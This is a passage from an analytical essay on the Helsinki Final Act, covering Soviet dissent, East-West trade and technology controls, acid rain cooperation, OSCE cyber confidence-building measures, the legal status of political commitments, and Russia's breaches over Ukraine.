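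The record from 1976 to 1978 also fits the theory quite well. Citizens organised around the text, foreigners took up their cases, and human rights became a regular part of diplomacy. It is harder to show that the Act started this process. Congress had already tied trade to emigration in 1974, a year before the Act. According to Richardson-Little and colleagues, the first Soviet dissidents to speak of human rights appeared in the late 1960s, while similar movements in East Germany and Bulgaria did not appear until the 1980s. All these countries signed the same document, so local conditions must have determined how people used it.

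Richardson-Little and colleagues also dispute the idea that the socialist countries had no ideas about rights of their own before Western ones arrived. The Soviet Union and its allies had long presented socialism as a superior system of rights, and by 1975 all the socialist governments of Europe had ratified the two UN covenants, ahead of Britain, France and the United States. Citizens could therefore use their governments' own socialist promises against them. In Poland, the intellectuals who began to help persecuted workers in 1976 avoided the language of human rights with them and talked about workplace problems instead.

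Of Czechoslovakia's more than 15 million people, about 1,900 had signed Charter 77 by the end of 1989. Solidarity had ten million members in Poland at its height, and at first it based many of its claims on the social and economic rights that the communist state itself proclaimed. In most communist countries, the opposition was too small before 1989 to threaten the government. Small groups did not weaken these regimes by themselves, but they could still matter once a regime weakened, because they had leaders and ideas ready. Havel, for example, became president of Czechoslovakia in December 1989.

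Economic decline is a rival explanation. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the price of oil collapsed in 1986, and Poland and Hungary owed large sums to Western lenders. These governments needed better relations with the West whatever they had signed. But economic trouble didn't require political reform. China's leaders opened their economy in the same decade while keeping tight political control, so something else must explain why Moscow released prisoners and stopped jamming foreign radio broadcasts.

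Gorbachev's choices explain much of what the Final Act alone does not. In December 1981 the Polish government, with strong Soviet encouragement, imposed martial law and interned thousands of Solidarity's members. In 1989 the same government allowed Solidarity to compete in an election, and Soviet troops did not intervene when it won. The Final Act's commitments applied both times, but by 1989 Moscow had become less willing to use force or to see its allies use it.

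Adamishin insists that the reforms were "our own initiative" and needed no push from outside. As a participant he had a motive to say so, and his account of Vienna shows Soviet officials making concessions so that the meeting would succeed. He also thinks that Soviet leaders, by refusing to follow the path laid out in the Act, brought on another round of confrontation that the country could not afford. If he is right, breaking the Helsinki promises made good relations with the West harder to obtain just as economic decline made Moscow need them more.

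Strong evidence shows that the Act shaped how people opposed communist governments and how Western diplomats criticised them. The evidence shows little general improvement in Soviet conduct before 1986. After that, the Act gave reformers in Moscow a list of changes that other governments would recognise and reward, which probably made some reforms come sooner or go further. It is much less likely that the promises would have brought down communist rule under a leader willing to keep using force. *The Helsinki process and the disintegration of the Soviet Union* (Fon Zaal', 2014) likewise treats the CSCE as one of several causes of the Soviet collapse.

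### Did Soviet leaders see the danger?

Soviet negotiators had fought for months to make Basket III subject to national laws, so they must have known it could cause trouble. According to the National Security Archive, excerpts from the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official, show that people on the Soviet side argued about the basket during the talks. The chief Soviet negotiator, Anatoly Kovalev, also recalled in *Looking Back on the Helsinki Final Act* (1995) how hard it was to make concessions on human rights and information.

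Historians disagree about how well Soviet leaders understood what the humanitarian provisions might do. The National Security Archive concludes that Brezhnev did not fully appreciate their potential effects. He believed he had an understanding with Washington that the Act was really about borders and non-interference. Adamishin thinks the conservatives who dominated the Politburo could not have overlooked such an obvious threat. In his view, they kept quiet because the conference was Brezhnev's project and because advisers had told Brezhnev that the West would never sign without human rights provisions. Some of those advisers also hoped the promises would help bring about reforms at home.

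Adamishin also says that the hardliners' aides read the Act closely only after the summit and were shocked by what they found. This could be reconciled with the rest of his account if the Politburo recognised the general danger but had not studied the details. The hardliners blamed Kovalev and kept him off the party's Central Committee. Officials then agreed informally to bury the humanitarian provisions, which was easier because those provisions had no legal force.

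The best guide to what the leadership expected is a report Andropov wrote in December 1975, five months after the signing. He counted 860 political prisoners, and 63,108 people the KGB had summoned for warnings between 1971 and 1974. He put the number of other "hostile elements" in the hundreds of thousands. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents despite foreign attention. Andropov therefore foresaw the criticism before the Moscow group existed, and thought the police could deal with its domestic effects.

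Andropov was right for about ten years, and Chinese officials who study the case may notice that. But his report did not allow for a change of mind within the party. Chernyaev read about Andropov's figures in January 1976 and wrote in his diary that he was astonished. Ten years later he became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser.

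## Which agreements on technology grew out of the Helsinki process?

While Andropov's police prepared to contain the effects of Basket III, other Soviet officials hoped Basket II would bring the Western machinery, credit and know-how that the Soviet economy needed. Most of those hopes were disappointed. Basket II led to one substantial agreement, a convention on air pollution that governments from both blocs signed in 1979. Decades later the OSCE adopted measures on cyber security, but these owe more to the military confidence-building measures of Basket I.

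### What Basket II asked of governments

On trade, the Final Act commits governments to "endeavour" to reduce "all kinds of obstacles". It recognises that most-favoured-nation treatment, which gives a country's goods the same low tariffs as other trading partners' goods, can be good for trade, but it does not oblige anyone to grant it. Soviet negotiators could get no more because the US Congress had just made such treatment depend on freedom to emigrate. Western governments obtained a clause against exports that flood a market and injure domestic producers.

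Other clauses dealt with the everyday difficulties of trade between the blocs. Governments were to help foreign firms find offices, hotel rooms and telephone lines. They recommended that contracts allow for arbitration in a third country, so that neither side had to trust the other's courts. They also approved of deals in which a Western firm built a complete factory in the East and took some of its output as payment, which suited countries short of Western currency.

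A government could satisfy most of these clauses by doing very little, and early practice was mixed. The US State Department allowed a wholly Soviet-owned company to deal in tractors in the United States, while the Soviet Union introduced visa procedures that made it harder for American business people to change their travel plans. The environmental chapter was more specific, recommending that governments set up a programme to monitor air pollution that travels long distances, "starting with sulphur dioxide".

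### The embargo that continued alongside it

Basket II names computers as a promising field for joint research, but Western governments refused to sell the Soviet Union their best ones. They coordinated this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies had set up in Paris in 1949. By 1975 its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the other members' consent.

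Like the Final Act, CoCom had no treaty behind it and worked by consensus. But its members wrote its control lists into their own export laws, so a company that ignored them could be prosecuted, whereas Basket II had no comparable legal enforcement.

Western governments could maintain the embargo without breaking the Final Act. It promises access to technology only "on a mutually advantageous basis," in fields that the partners have agreed on, and with respect for existing multilateral agreements. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell Moscow a very powerful computer, the Cyber 76. Soviet officials wanted it for weather research, another of the fields that Basket II lists, but the machine could also have done military calculations. The next year Carter blocked the sale of a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, this time in response to the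 trials of dissidents.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. For nearly twenty years after Helsinki, Western governments encouraged technological cooperation in general but prohibited it wherever they saw a military risk.

### Scientific exchanges after Sakharov's exile

Scientific contacts were also easy to stop. On 22 January 1980, after Andrei Sakharov had condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet authorities exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. In February the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for six months. It later extended the suspension but allowed visits by individual researchers to continue. The Carter administration had separately cut back official scientific contacts because of Afghanistan.

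None of this clearly broke the Final Act, which lets scientists and their institutions decide whether to work together. That same month, scientists from the 35 countries met in Hamburg at a forum the Act had called for. Western participants protested about Sakharov, and the final report, which the Soviet delegation accepted, described respect for human rights as one of the foundations of better scientific cooperation. Sakharov nevertheless remained in Gorky until Gorbachev let him return in December 1986. The boycott had no obvious effect on his treatment, and it deprived both academies of a regular channel of communication.

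### How acid rain became an East-West subject

Cooperation on air pollution survived the same crisis. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a newspaper article of October 1967 by the Swedish scientist Svante Odén. Odén had noticed that rain and lakes in Scandinavia were becoming more acidic, and blamed sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories in other countries. Sweden raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly Western industrial states. Delegates there thought sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. They changed their minds when the Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

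Eleven countries then agreed to measure how sulphur moved across Western Europe, and the Norwegian Institute for Air Research coordinated the work. But much of Europe's sulphur came from communist countries, which did not belong to the OECD. In December 1974, while diplomats in Geneva were still drafting the Final Act, the Norwegian institute invited experts to Oslo to outline a programme for the whole continent. The Final Act refers to that meeting and recommends building on its results.

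Some historians have credited Leonid Brezhnev with starting this cooperation, because he proposed all-European congresses on the environment, transport and energy after the Helsinki summit. The historian Rachel Rothschild found instead that Norwegian scientists and environmental officials initiated it, according to New York University's *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016). They had to overcome Soviet reluctance to reveal the locations of power plants and to allow monitoring stations on Soviet territory. The two accounts are compatible if Norway proposed the project and Brezhnev's wish for a success in Basket II made Soviet officials more willing to join it.

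The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) began in 1977 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which included countries from both blocs.

### What shared monitoring could reveal

EMEP combined three kinds of information. Governments reported their emissions, stations measured sulphur in air and rain, and a computer model used weather data to estimate where each country's pollution came down. The OECD project had called tables of such estimates "blame matrices".

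| Source | Emissions | Falls on country A | Falls on country B | Falls at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Country B | 40 | 4 | 30 | 6 |

Country B receives 60 units of sulphur a year, half of them from Country A. If B closed all its power stations, 30 units would still arrive, so B cannot solve its problem alone. If both countries cut their emissions by 30 per cent, B would receive 42 units.

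The stations also offer a partial check on what governments report. Suppose A claims to emit only 70 units. The model predicts that B will receive 21 units from A and 30 from itself, a total of 51, but B's stations measure 60. The model may be wrong, so the gap does not prove that A lied, but A will have to answer questions about it. B can make this check from its own territory, without sending inspectors to A's power plants. The programme was probably easier for a secretive government to accept because it didn't require inspections and because a station measures pollution from many sources at once rather than from individual plants.

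### A convention without targets, then a 30 per cent cut

In Geneva in November 1979, governments from both blocs signed a legally binding convention on air pollution. Its preamble mentions UNECE's part in carrying out "the pertinent provisions of the Final Act" (UNECE's *Convention On Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*). The convention entered into force in 1983, during some of the worst years of East-West relations.

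It was a framework treaty, which sets up institutions and general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The parties promised to exchange information, consult one another and continue EMEP. They promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it gradually as far as possible, and they set no numerical target or deadline.

Large Western polluters were the main opponents of stronger terms, so the dispute did not simply divide East from West. The historical chapter *Combatting "Acid Rain"* describes an unexpected alliance between the Nordic countries and the Soviet Union. In Rothschild's account, Norway used its technical cooperation with the East to win Eastern support for UN negotiations, then used that support to bring Western polluters into the talks.

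West Germany soon changed its position. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was damaging the soil of European forests, and newspapers published many photographs of dying trees. Many of the warnings were exaggerated, as Grennfelt and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers never established that acid rain was the only cause. But the countries that most wanted action formed a "club" within the convention and aimed to cut emissions by 30 per cent.

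Their aim became a protocol, which governments signed in Helsinki in July 1985. Each party had to reduce its sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. A country could therefore comply by reducing the sulphur that crossed its borders, even if its total emissions fell by less. That suited the Soviet Union, which could concentrate its efforts in the west of its very large territory. Britain, the United States and Poland did not sign.

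### How much did the agreement cause?

According to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, the protocol's 21 parties together cut their emissions by more than half by 1993. All of them met the target, and eleven achieved cuts of at least 60 per cent. AirClim (2019), a Swedish environmental organisation, estimates that sulphur dioxide emissions from land-based sources in Europe have fallen by nearly 90 per cent since 1980.

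The protocol itself accounts for much less than the total reduction in emissions. Governments chose whether to join, and those already planning to cut emissions had the least reason to stay out. Every party reached the target and half of them cut twice as much as required, so the target was probably close to what they expected to do anyway. Falling coal use and later European Union law also reduced emissions.

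Eastern Europe provides the clearest evidence that some countries appear in the statistics as successes although the treaty had little to do with their lower emissions. Grennfelt and colleagues report that several communist governments signed the protocol but made very slow progress in cutting emissions during the 1980s. Their emissions fell substantially only around 1990, when the regimes and much of their heavy industry collapsed.

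The convention more strongly influenced what governments knew and what they negotiated next. In 1988 the parties decided to base new limits on critical loads, the amount of pollution an ecosystem can absorb without lasting harm. Each country mapped its own critical loads, and a computer model at an institute near Vienna then calculated the cheapest way to bring pollution closer to those levels. The parties used the results to set different ceilings for different countries in a second sulphur protocol in 1994. They could hardly have negotiated such ceilings without years of shared measurements.

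The Final Act deserves a modest share of the credit. The science predated it, and the Nordic countries would have pursued a Western agreement without it. But the CSCE gave them a promise they could cite to the communist governments and a reason to move the subject from the OECD to a body where those governments had seats.

### The OSCE's cyber measures

Cyber attacks also cross borders, but a state can hide who launched them. In 2012 the OSCE set up a working group to reduce the risk that these attacks would lead to conflict. Its members agreed on 11 confidence-building measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. The OSCE's *Decision No. 1202* (2016) requires governments to carry out the measures in line with the Helsinki Final Act. All 57 OSCE states have made a political commitment to them.

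The first 11 mainly concern openness. Governments share their views of threats, their national strategies and the names of officials to call in an emergency. The later five concern cooperation, for example between the authorities that protect power grids, or with companies that discover flaws in software. In *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, Pleil (2025) examined what governments had done about each one. The table gives some of the results.

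| Subject | What governments agreed to do | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Name officials whom other states can reach | All but one state have named at least one |
| Consultations | Talk when an incident could cause tension | Tested in exercises in 2024 and 2025, never used in a real case |
| National strategies | Share policies and programmes | Over 200 documents online by 2019, less use of the platform since |
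| Terminology | Share definitions and work towards a common glossary | A list of over 2,000 terms, but no further work on common definitions |
| Severity of incidents | Adopt national scales | 35 states have one or are developing one |
| Software flaws | Encourage responsible reporting | Few states have a national policy |

The contact network is the most useful of these. In 2015 only about 60 per cent of the states had named a contact. The OSCE's staff test the network twice a year, either by asking officials to confirm their details within 24 hours or by giving them an invented incident to handle within 48 hours. The staff report the results without naming countries, which spares slow governments embarrassment but also reduces the pressure on them to improve. The contacts also meet in person, and 86 officials from 51 states attended the June 2024 meeting, according to OSCE figures.

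A few governments have described using the network for real incidents. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during one, and the Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. These effects are small but observable, and they are the kind the measures were meant to have.

By Pleil's criteria, 11 of the 16 measures are "widely implemented", at least in part. That count is generous because it includes the consultation measure, based on the exercises alone, and a measure on cybercrime laws, which most states had adopted for other reasons. Measures with a definite task, such as naming an official, have a better record than general commitments to "share information".

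### What happened when a participant was the attacker

Russia took part in all of this. In December 2015, two years after the first set of measures, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack. Less than three months after the blackout, Russia joined the consensus for the second set, including the measure on protecting critical infrastructure. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016) described the working group's purpose as promoting cooperation and transparency.

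In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and Western governments again blamed Russian military intelligence. An hour before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, an attack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and several other European countries. The UK government has since told the OSCE that Russia has become significantly more willing to take risks in cyberspace.

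The measures do not forbid any of these attacks. They are meant to prevent conflicts that nobody wants, such as one in which a government blames a neighbour for the work of criminals. They help little when a state attacks on purpose, since it will not use a hotline to explain an operation that depends on surprise. Unlike a large military exercise, an intrusion into a power grid may stay hidden for months, so other governments cannot treat its absence from a list as evidence that it has not happened.

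The network stayed open after the invasion. Pleil notes that Germany began in May 2022 to share more reports of major incidents through it because of the tension, including one about a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for German towns. Pleil also reports that all participating states engaged constructively in the 2024 exercise on consultations. The measures therefore remain in use, mostly among governments that already want to help one another, but they have not visibly restrained Russia. Other organisations have copied them, including the United Nations, which agreed on its own set in 2023, with a worldwide directory of contacts.

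### Kleinwächter's proposal for a Helsinki process in cyberspace

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a German scholar and former board member of the organisation that manages internet domain names, wanted to borrow much more from 1975 than the confidence-building measures. A UN working group had counted more than 600 internet-related policy issues in 2015, and *Towards a Holistic Approach for Internet Related Public Policy Making* (Kleinwächter, 2018) starts from the problem that different bodies were negotiating them separately, with little contact. Negotiators could, for instance, agree on a cyber security treaty that restricted free expression, or a trade agreement that weakened privacy, without having discussed those effects.

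Kleinwächter proposed sorting the issues into four baskets: cyber security, the digital economy, human rights and technology. He placed artificial intelligence under the digital economy and autonomous weapons under cyber security. A Conference on Security and Cooperation in Cyberspace would connect the existing negotiations and draft a non-binding final act, in which companies, civil society groups and technical experts would make commitments alongside governments.

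Kleinwächter considered four places where the conference could develop. One was the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting that could invite reports from the various negotiations and send messages back. The others were the UN's 2025 review of its World Summit on the Information Society, a new process, and a sequel to NetMundial, a 2014 conference in São Paulo where governments and private groups agreed on principles for the internet.

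Kleinwächter concedes that the comparison with Helsinki has limits. The CSCE covered Europe and North America, while a conference on cyberspace would have to cover the world and offer something to developing countries and to powers such as China, India and Brazil. Only governments negotiated in 1975. The CSCE was also one central negotiation, whereas the new conference would be decentralised, because he considers it an illusion to expect a single negotiation to cover all these issues.

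The last difference is more damaging than Kleinwächter allows. He admires the uneven trades that the baskets permitted, but these depended on the same governments approving the whole package. If separate bodies settle security, trade and human rights, a government that dislikes the result on human rights cannot withhold its consent on security. Negotiators would learn from reports and liaison officers what was happening elsewhere, but this would give them nothing to bargain with.

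No such conference has taken place. The commission that published the proposal, a group of officials and experts on cyber stability, issued its final report in 2019 and recommended norms of behaviour instead. NetMundial's sequel did not take place until 2024, and it produced guidelines for running open consultations. The UN review ended in December 2025 by making the Internet Governance Forum permanent, without a final act or four baskets. Meanwhile, Kleinwächter had continued to call for diplomacy to make peace in cyberspace, including in an essay published in Italian, *Cercasi vincitori del Premio Nobel per la Pace* ("Nobel Peace Prize winners wanted") (Kleinwächter, 2022).

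## What could a promise without legal force do, and what could it not prevent?

Like the Helsinki Final Act, Kleinwächter's proposed final act for cyberspace would have had no legal force. The 35 governments that signed in 1975 deliberately made the Act non-binding, which helped them agree on subjects that many of them would not have put into a treaty. But Russia broke the Act's central promises when it invaded Ukraine in 2014, and again on a far larger scale in 2022. Would Russia have been more likely to keep a treaty?

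### A text that nobody could register

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires UN members to register every treaty with the UN, which publishes it. A government cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The last page of the Final Act asks Finland to send the text to the UN Secretary-General, but describes it as "not eligible for registration under Article 102". Finland's covering letter, which the major governments had helped to draft, explained that a treaty would have been eligible.

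The wording is roundabout because some governments did not want to say outright that the Act was not a treaty. *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* lists the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania as the objectors (Schachter, 1977). The Soviet government probably wanted its text on frontiers to look as solemn as possible.

Harold Russell, a leading member of the American delegation, describes its last worry about the Final Act's legal status in *The Helsinki Declaration* (Russell, 1976). The document on military exercises said that states "will" give notice, which could sound like a legal duty. The United States therefore put on record that it did not regard the document as legally binding, and no delegation objected. The title "Final Act" did not settle whether the agreement was binding, since governments had used the same title in 1963 for a binding agreement on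 radio frequencies.

Fastenrath (1997), in *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents*, reads the Final Act's clause on registration as a disclaimer of legal force and reports that lawyers no longer dispute this reading. Helmut Schmidt told the summit much the same: "This Conference has created no new international law for Europe."

Other features of the Act made it harder to ignore. Presidents, prime ministers and party leaders signed it in person and declared "their determination to act in accordance with" it. Each state also had to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible. A leader who broke the promise would have to explain why to a public that could read it, even though the leader would not face a court.

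### What "politically binding" means

Governments in the OSCE describe their commitments as "politically binding", and Schachter's article is still a good guide to what the phrase means. A state that breaks a political commitment owes no compensation, and nobody can take it to court, but that does not entitle it to act as if it had never made the promise.

Schachter distinguishes two effects of a promise without legal force. Inside a government, it works as an instruction to officials to change their practice. If ministers have promised to look favourably on family visits, the passport office should start approving more of them. Between governments, it gives each party a right to complain, even about a subject that used to be purely domestic, because a state that makes a promise to others about its own conduct makes that conduct partly their business. Western diplomats relied on this argument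 when Soviet officials cited the principle of non-intervention.

Promises without legal force can last. In 1908 Japan agreed to limit the emigration of labourers to the United States, and the United States agreed not to pass a law that singled out Japanese immigrants. Schachter thinks the agreement was probably not binding, yet both sides kept it for nearly two decades. It ended in 1924, when Congress passed a discriminatory law.

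A political commitment can also acquire legal effects that its authors did not give it. Fastenrath mentions a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice cited the Helsinki principles as evidence that states accept the ban on force as law. In the early 1990s, Germany signed treaties with Romania, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that made CSCE promises about national minorities legally binding on the signatories.

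In 1989 Hungary used the Final Act to justify breaking a legally binding treaty with East Germany. It had promised to stop East Germans from fleeing to the West through Hungary, but in September it let them cross into Austria, citing the Act and later CSCE documents. Fastenrath doubts that this was legally sound, because Principle X puts legal obligations ahead of the Act. Hungary could defend itself only by arguing that the treaty was void because it violated fundamental human rights. Hungarian leaders also wanted West German goodwill and loans, so the Act was probably more a justification than a motive.

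### What governments gained and gave up

| | Political commitment | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Taking effect | Usually on adoption | Usually after ratification |
| Changing the terms | A new text at a later meeting | Often a second ratification |
| Role of parliament | Often none | Often a vote |
| Answer to a breach | Criticism, and unfriendly but lawful steps such as ending cooperation | The same, plus claims for compensation and some steps that would otherwise be unlawful |
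| Leaving | No set procedure | Usually a formal notice and a waiting period |

Governments probably gained most from a non-binding text by avoiding ratification. Fastenrath thinks they worried that their parliaments would delay or defeat the Final Act. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and several senators had even asked Ford to postpone the summit. Ratification can also take years, as it did for the Treaty on Open Skies, one of the few CSCE agreements that governments made legally binding. The treaty, which allows observation flights over its members' territory, was signed in March 1992 and entered into force in January 2002.

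Political commitments are also easier to revise than treaties. Governments replaced the 1990 rules on military exercises and information with new versions four times, and no parliament had to vote. The 1999 update to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe never entered into force because most of the parties did not ratify it.

The third gain was that the Act could cover a wide range of subjects. Few governments would have accepted binding duties on marriages, newspapers, trade statistics and troop movements in a single text. A lawyer drafting a treaty also has to consider how a court might read each sentence, and phrases such as "favourably consider" would have led to many disputes.

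Governments lost some credibility in exchange for these gains. The US State Department feared that enthusiasm about Helsinki would increase pressure to withdraw American troops from Europe, so it stressed that the documents were not legally binding. According to Russell, opponents of the conference saw this as a cover-up, while supporters thought it belittled some useful steps. When a government tells its public that a promise is not law, it makes it easier for others to treat the promise lightly.

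Parliaments also lost some control. A 1972 US law required the executive to send Congress its international agreements within 60 days, but the State Department did not count political commitments as international agreements. Congress could therefore be left unaware of them. Schachter's example is a set of letters in which Richard Nixon gave South Vietnam's president "absolute assurances" of military retaliation if the North broke the peace agreement. In 2022 Congress extended the reporting duty to important non-binding agreements.

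### The invasion of Ukraine

Russian troops took control of Crimea in February 2014, and Russia annexed it in March. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, and that September it proclaimed the annexation of four more regions. It still did not control all of them in November 2026, according to *Russia keeps violating a major Cold War deal* (Averre, 2026). These actions contradict the Final Act's principles on force, frontiers and territorial integrity. Under Principle II, no "consideration may be invoked" to justify force that breaks it.

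Russia also stopped cooperating with the procedures meant to give warning. In February 2022 Ukraine used the OSCE's rules on unusual military activity to ask what the Russian troops near its border were doing, and received no answer. Bond adds that in recent years Russia has refused to allow inspections of military activity or to work with the experts other governments appoint to investigate human rights violations. The procedures still had some value, because Russia's refusal to explain the presence of 100,000 troops was a warning. But they could not make Russia reply, and Ukraine's neighbours already knew from satellite pictures that the troops were there.

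### How one objection can close a mission

The OSCE had sent monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, with Russia's consent. These unarmed civilians reported on the fighting in the east, but Russia kept them out of Crimea and later hindered their work in occupied parts of the Donbas. Their mandate needed regular renewal by consensus, and it expired on 31 March 2022 because Russia refused to extend it. Most of the international staff had left by then. A smaller OSCE office that ran projects in Ukraine closed in June for the same reason. In September 2021, Russia had ended a mission that observed two checkpoints on its own side of the border. Three Ukrainians who had worked for the monitoring mission were still in Russian custody in December 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026).

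Russia had forced OSCE missions to close before. Bond describes how a team of six foreign staff in Chechnya helped broker the agreement that ended the first war there in 1996. Russia prevented the team from working during the second war and had it shut down. After invading Georgia in 2008, it made sure the OSCE mission there closed too.

The OSCE's annual budget, which requires consensus, became a second means of pressure. *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026) describes a five-year deadlock. Without a new budget, the organisation could spend only a month's allowance at a time, based on its 2021 budget, so it could not plan ahead. Governments approved a budget in March 2026 and another, for 2027, that November. Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Moscow had joined the consensus because the drafters listened to its objections, as Mamrov (2026) reported for the Russian state news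 site Vesti. The 2027 budget is €123.2 million, 0.1 per cent more than in 2026, with no increase for the OSCE's human rights institutions, which Moscow distrusts.

The consensus rule has barely changed since 1973, but an objection has a different effect when a decision has to be renewed. In Geneva the rule helped produce an agreement, because Moscow was waiting for one. A mission, however, closes if its mandate is not renewed by consensus, so a government that wants it gone only has to object.

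Growth from 35 to 57 states also made agreement harder. If, for illustration, each state independently had a 1 per cent chance of blocking a given decision, the decision would pass about 70 per cent of the time with 35 states and about 56 per cent of the time with 57. The chance that all 57 states would approve five such decisions in a row would be less than 6 per cent.

Other governments have found ways around the veto. After the office in Ukraine closed, the OSCE started a support programme there with voluntary contributions from 36 donors. In July 2025 Finland launched a wider fund, to which 16 countries had pledged nearly €16.5 million by August. Nearly all the donors are European, and the United States is not among them (Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet, *The Helsinki + 50 Commemoration*, 2025). The fund keeps some work going, but it is small compared with the regular budget. Russia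 complains that the fund lets Western countries pay for projects they favour without asking anyone else.

### Consensus minus one

In January 1992, ministers of the participating states agreed in Prague on an exception to the rule that any one state could block a decision. If a state committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its promises on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the others could act without its consent. They could issue declarations or take other political steps, but these could apply only outside that state's territory. Diplomats call this exception "consensus minus one".

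In July 1992 the CSCE states suspended Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro, because of its part in the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia returned in November 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power. The suspension made the country's isolation plain, but the war went on until 1995. The suspension also led to the departure of CSCE monitors from Kosovo and two other regions in 1993, because Yugoslavia refused to let them stay while it was shut out of the organisation.

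Consensus minus one works only if no state objects except the one being suspended. In 1992 even Russia went along with suspending Yugoslavia, but Russia itself can count on Belarus to object. Russia could also argue that the exception covers human rights, not war. Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet consider the question of expelling members a dead end. Kantaria also advises against suspension, so that the OSCE stays a place where opponents can talk, and recommends more flexible procedures instead.

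### Would a treaty have held?

Many of the commitments Russia broke when it seized Crimea were already legally binding. The UN Charter, which is a treaty, forbids the use of force against another state's territory. Russia and Ukraine had also confirmed their existing border in a 1997 friendship treaty that was still in force. Making the Final Act legally binding would have added a third treaty to the two that Russia broke.

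The binding agreements on arms in Europe fared no better. Governments ratified the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, admitted inspectors and destroyed tens of thousands of heavy weapons to meet its ceilings. But the treaty set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. A 1999 revision replaced the bloc limits with national ceilings, and NATO governments would not ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, although the treaty allowed only withdrawal, and withdrew in November 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

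The Treaty on Open Skies has lost its two most important members. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia left in December 2021. The treaty continues among the remaining parties, most of them European, but they can no longer use it to fly observation missions over Russia.

Two treaties are a small sample, and both dealt with military hardware, where a change in the balance of power quickly makes old terms look unfair. One useful comparison is the political commitment through which many of the same governments limited their troop numbers in 1992. Both sets of limits broadly held in the 1990s, when armies were shrinking anyway, and both lost their effect once Russia and the West fell out. The legal form does not seem to have determined how long either set lasted.

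Legal force mattered more after the invasion. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation based on a treaty, expelled Russia the same month, because its rules allow a majority of members to expel a state without that state's consent. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine. Russia ignored both courts, but their rulings give Ukraine a stronger basis for claiming compensation than the Final Act could.

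A treaty would not have ended the OSCE's paralysis either. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member, but Russia vetoed its draft resolution on the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Council of Europe could act because its voting rules did not let Russia block the decision. Either a treaty or a political agreement can contain such a rule, as the OSCE's "consensus minus one" shows, but governments have to accept it before they need it.

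The Russian commentator Fyodor Lukyanov (2025) argues that the Helsinki principles rested on a stable balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and lost their meaning when that balance disappeared. His explanation for the breakdown fits some of the evidence better than a lack of legal force does, because treaties failed along with political commitments, and the countries that Russia invaded, Georgia and Ukraine, belonged to no alliance that would defend them. But the balance of power explains only why Russia was able to attack, not why it decided to, since many states could attack a weaker neighbour and do not.

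### Moscow's case and the reply to it

Russian officials say that the West broke the Helsinki bargain first. Their argument starts from the Final Act's preamble, which recognises "the indivisibility of security in Europe", the idea that no country can be safe while its neighbours are not. OSCE states made this more specific in the 1999 Charter for European Security, pledging not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others. NATO began to admit former communist countries that year. Moscow argues that each enlargement, the prospect of Ukrainian membership and later European military aid to Kyiv made Russia less secure. In December 2021 it demanded that NATO rule out admitting Ukraine and restrict its military activity in Eastern Europe. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general, told Averre that Russia was now "encircled by NATO".

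Moscow can also point to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, which the UN Security Council had not authorised. Bond considers the intervention morally justifiable but admits that it "hardly respected the Helsinki principles". He also accepts part of the Russian complaint about double standards, since Western governments sent OSCE missions to post-communist countries but kept the organisation out of Northern Ireland.

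Defenders of NATO enlargement reply by citing Principle I, which gives every state the right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance". Diplomats call this the Hamlet clause, and the Soviet Union accepted it in 1975. In May 1990, George H. W. Bush asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether it applied to a united Germany. Gorbachev agreed that it did, to the dismay of his advisers, and Germany stayed in NATO. The 1999 charter repeats the right to choose alliances in the same paragraph as the promise not to gain security at others' expense.

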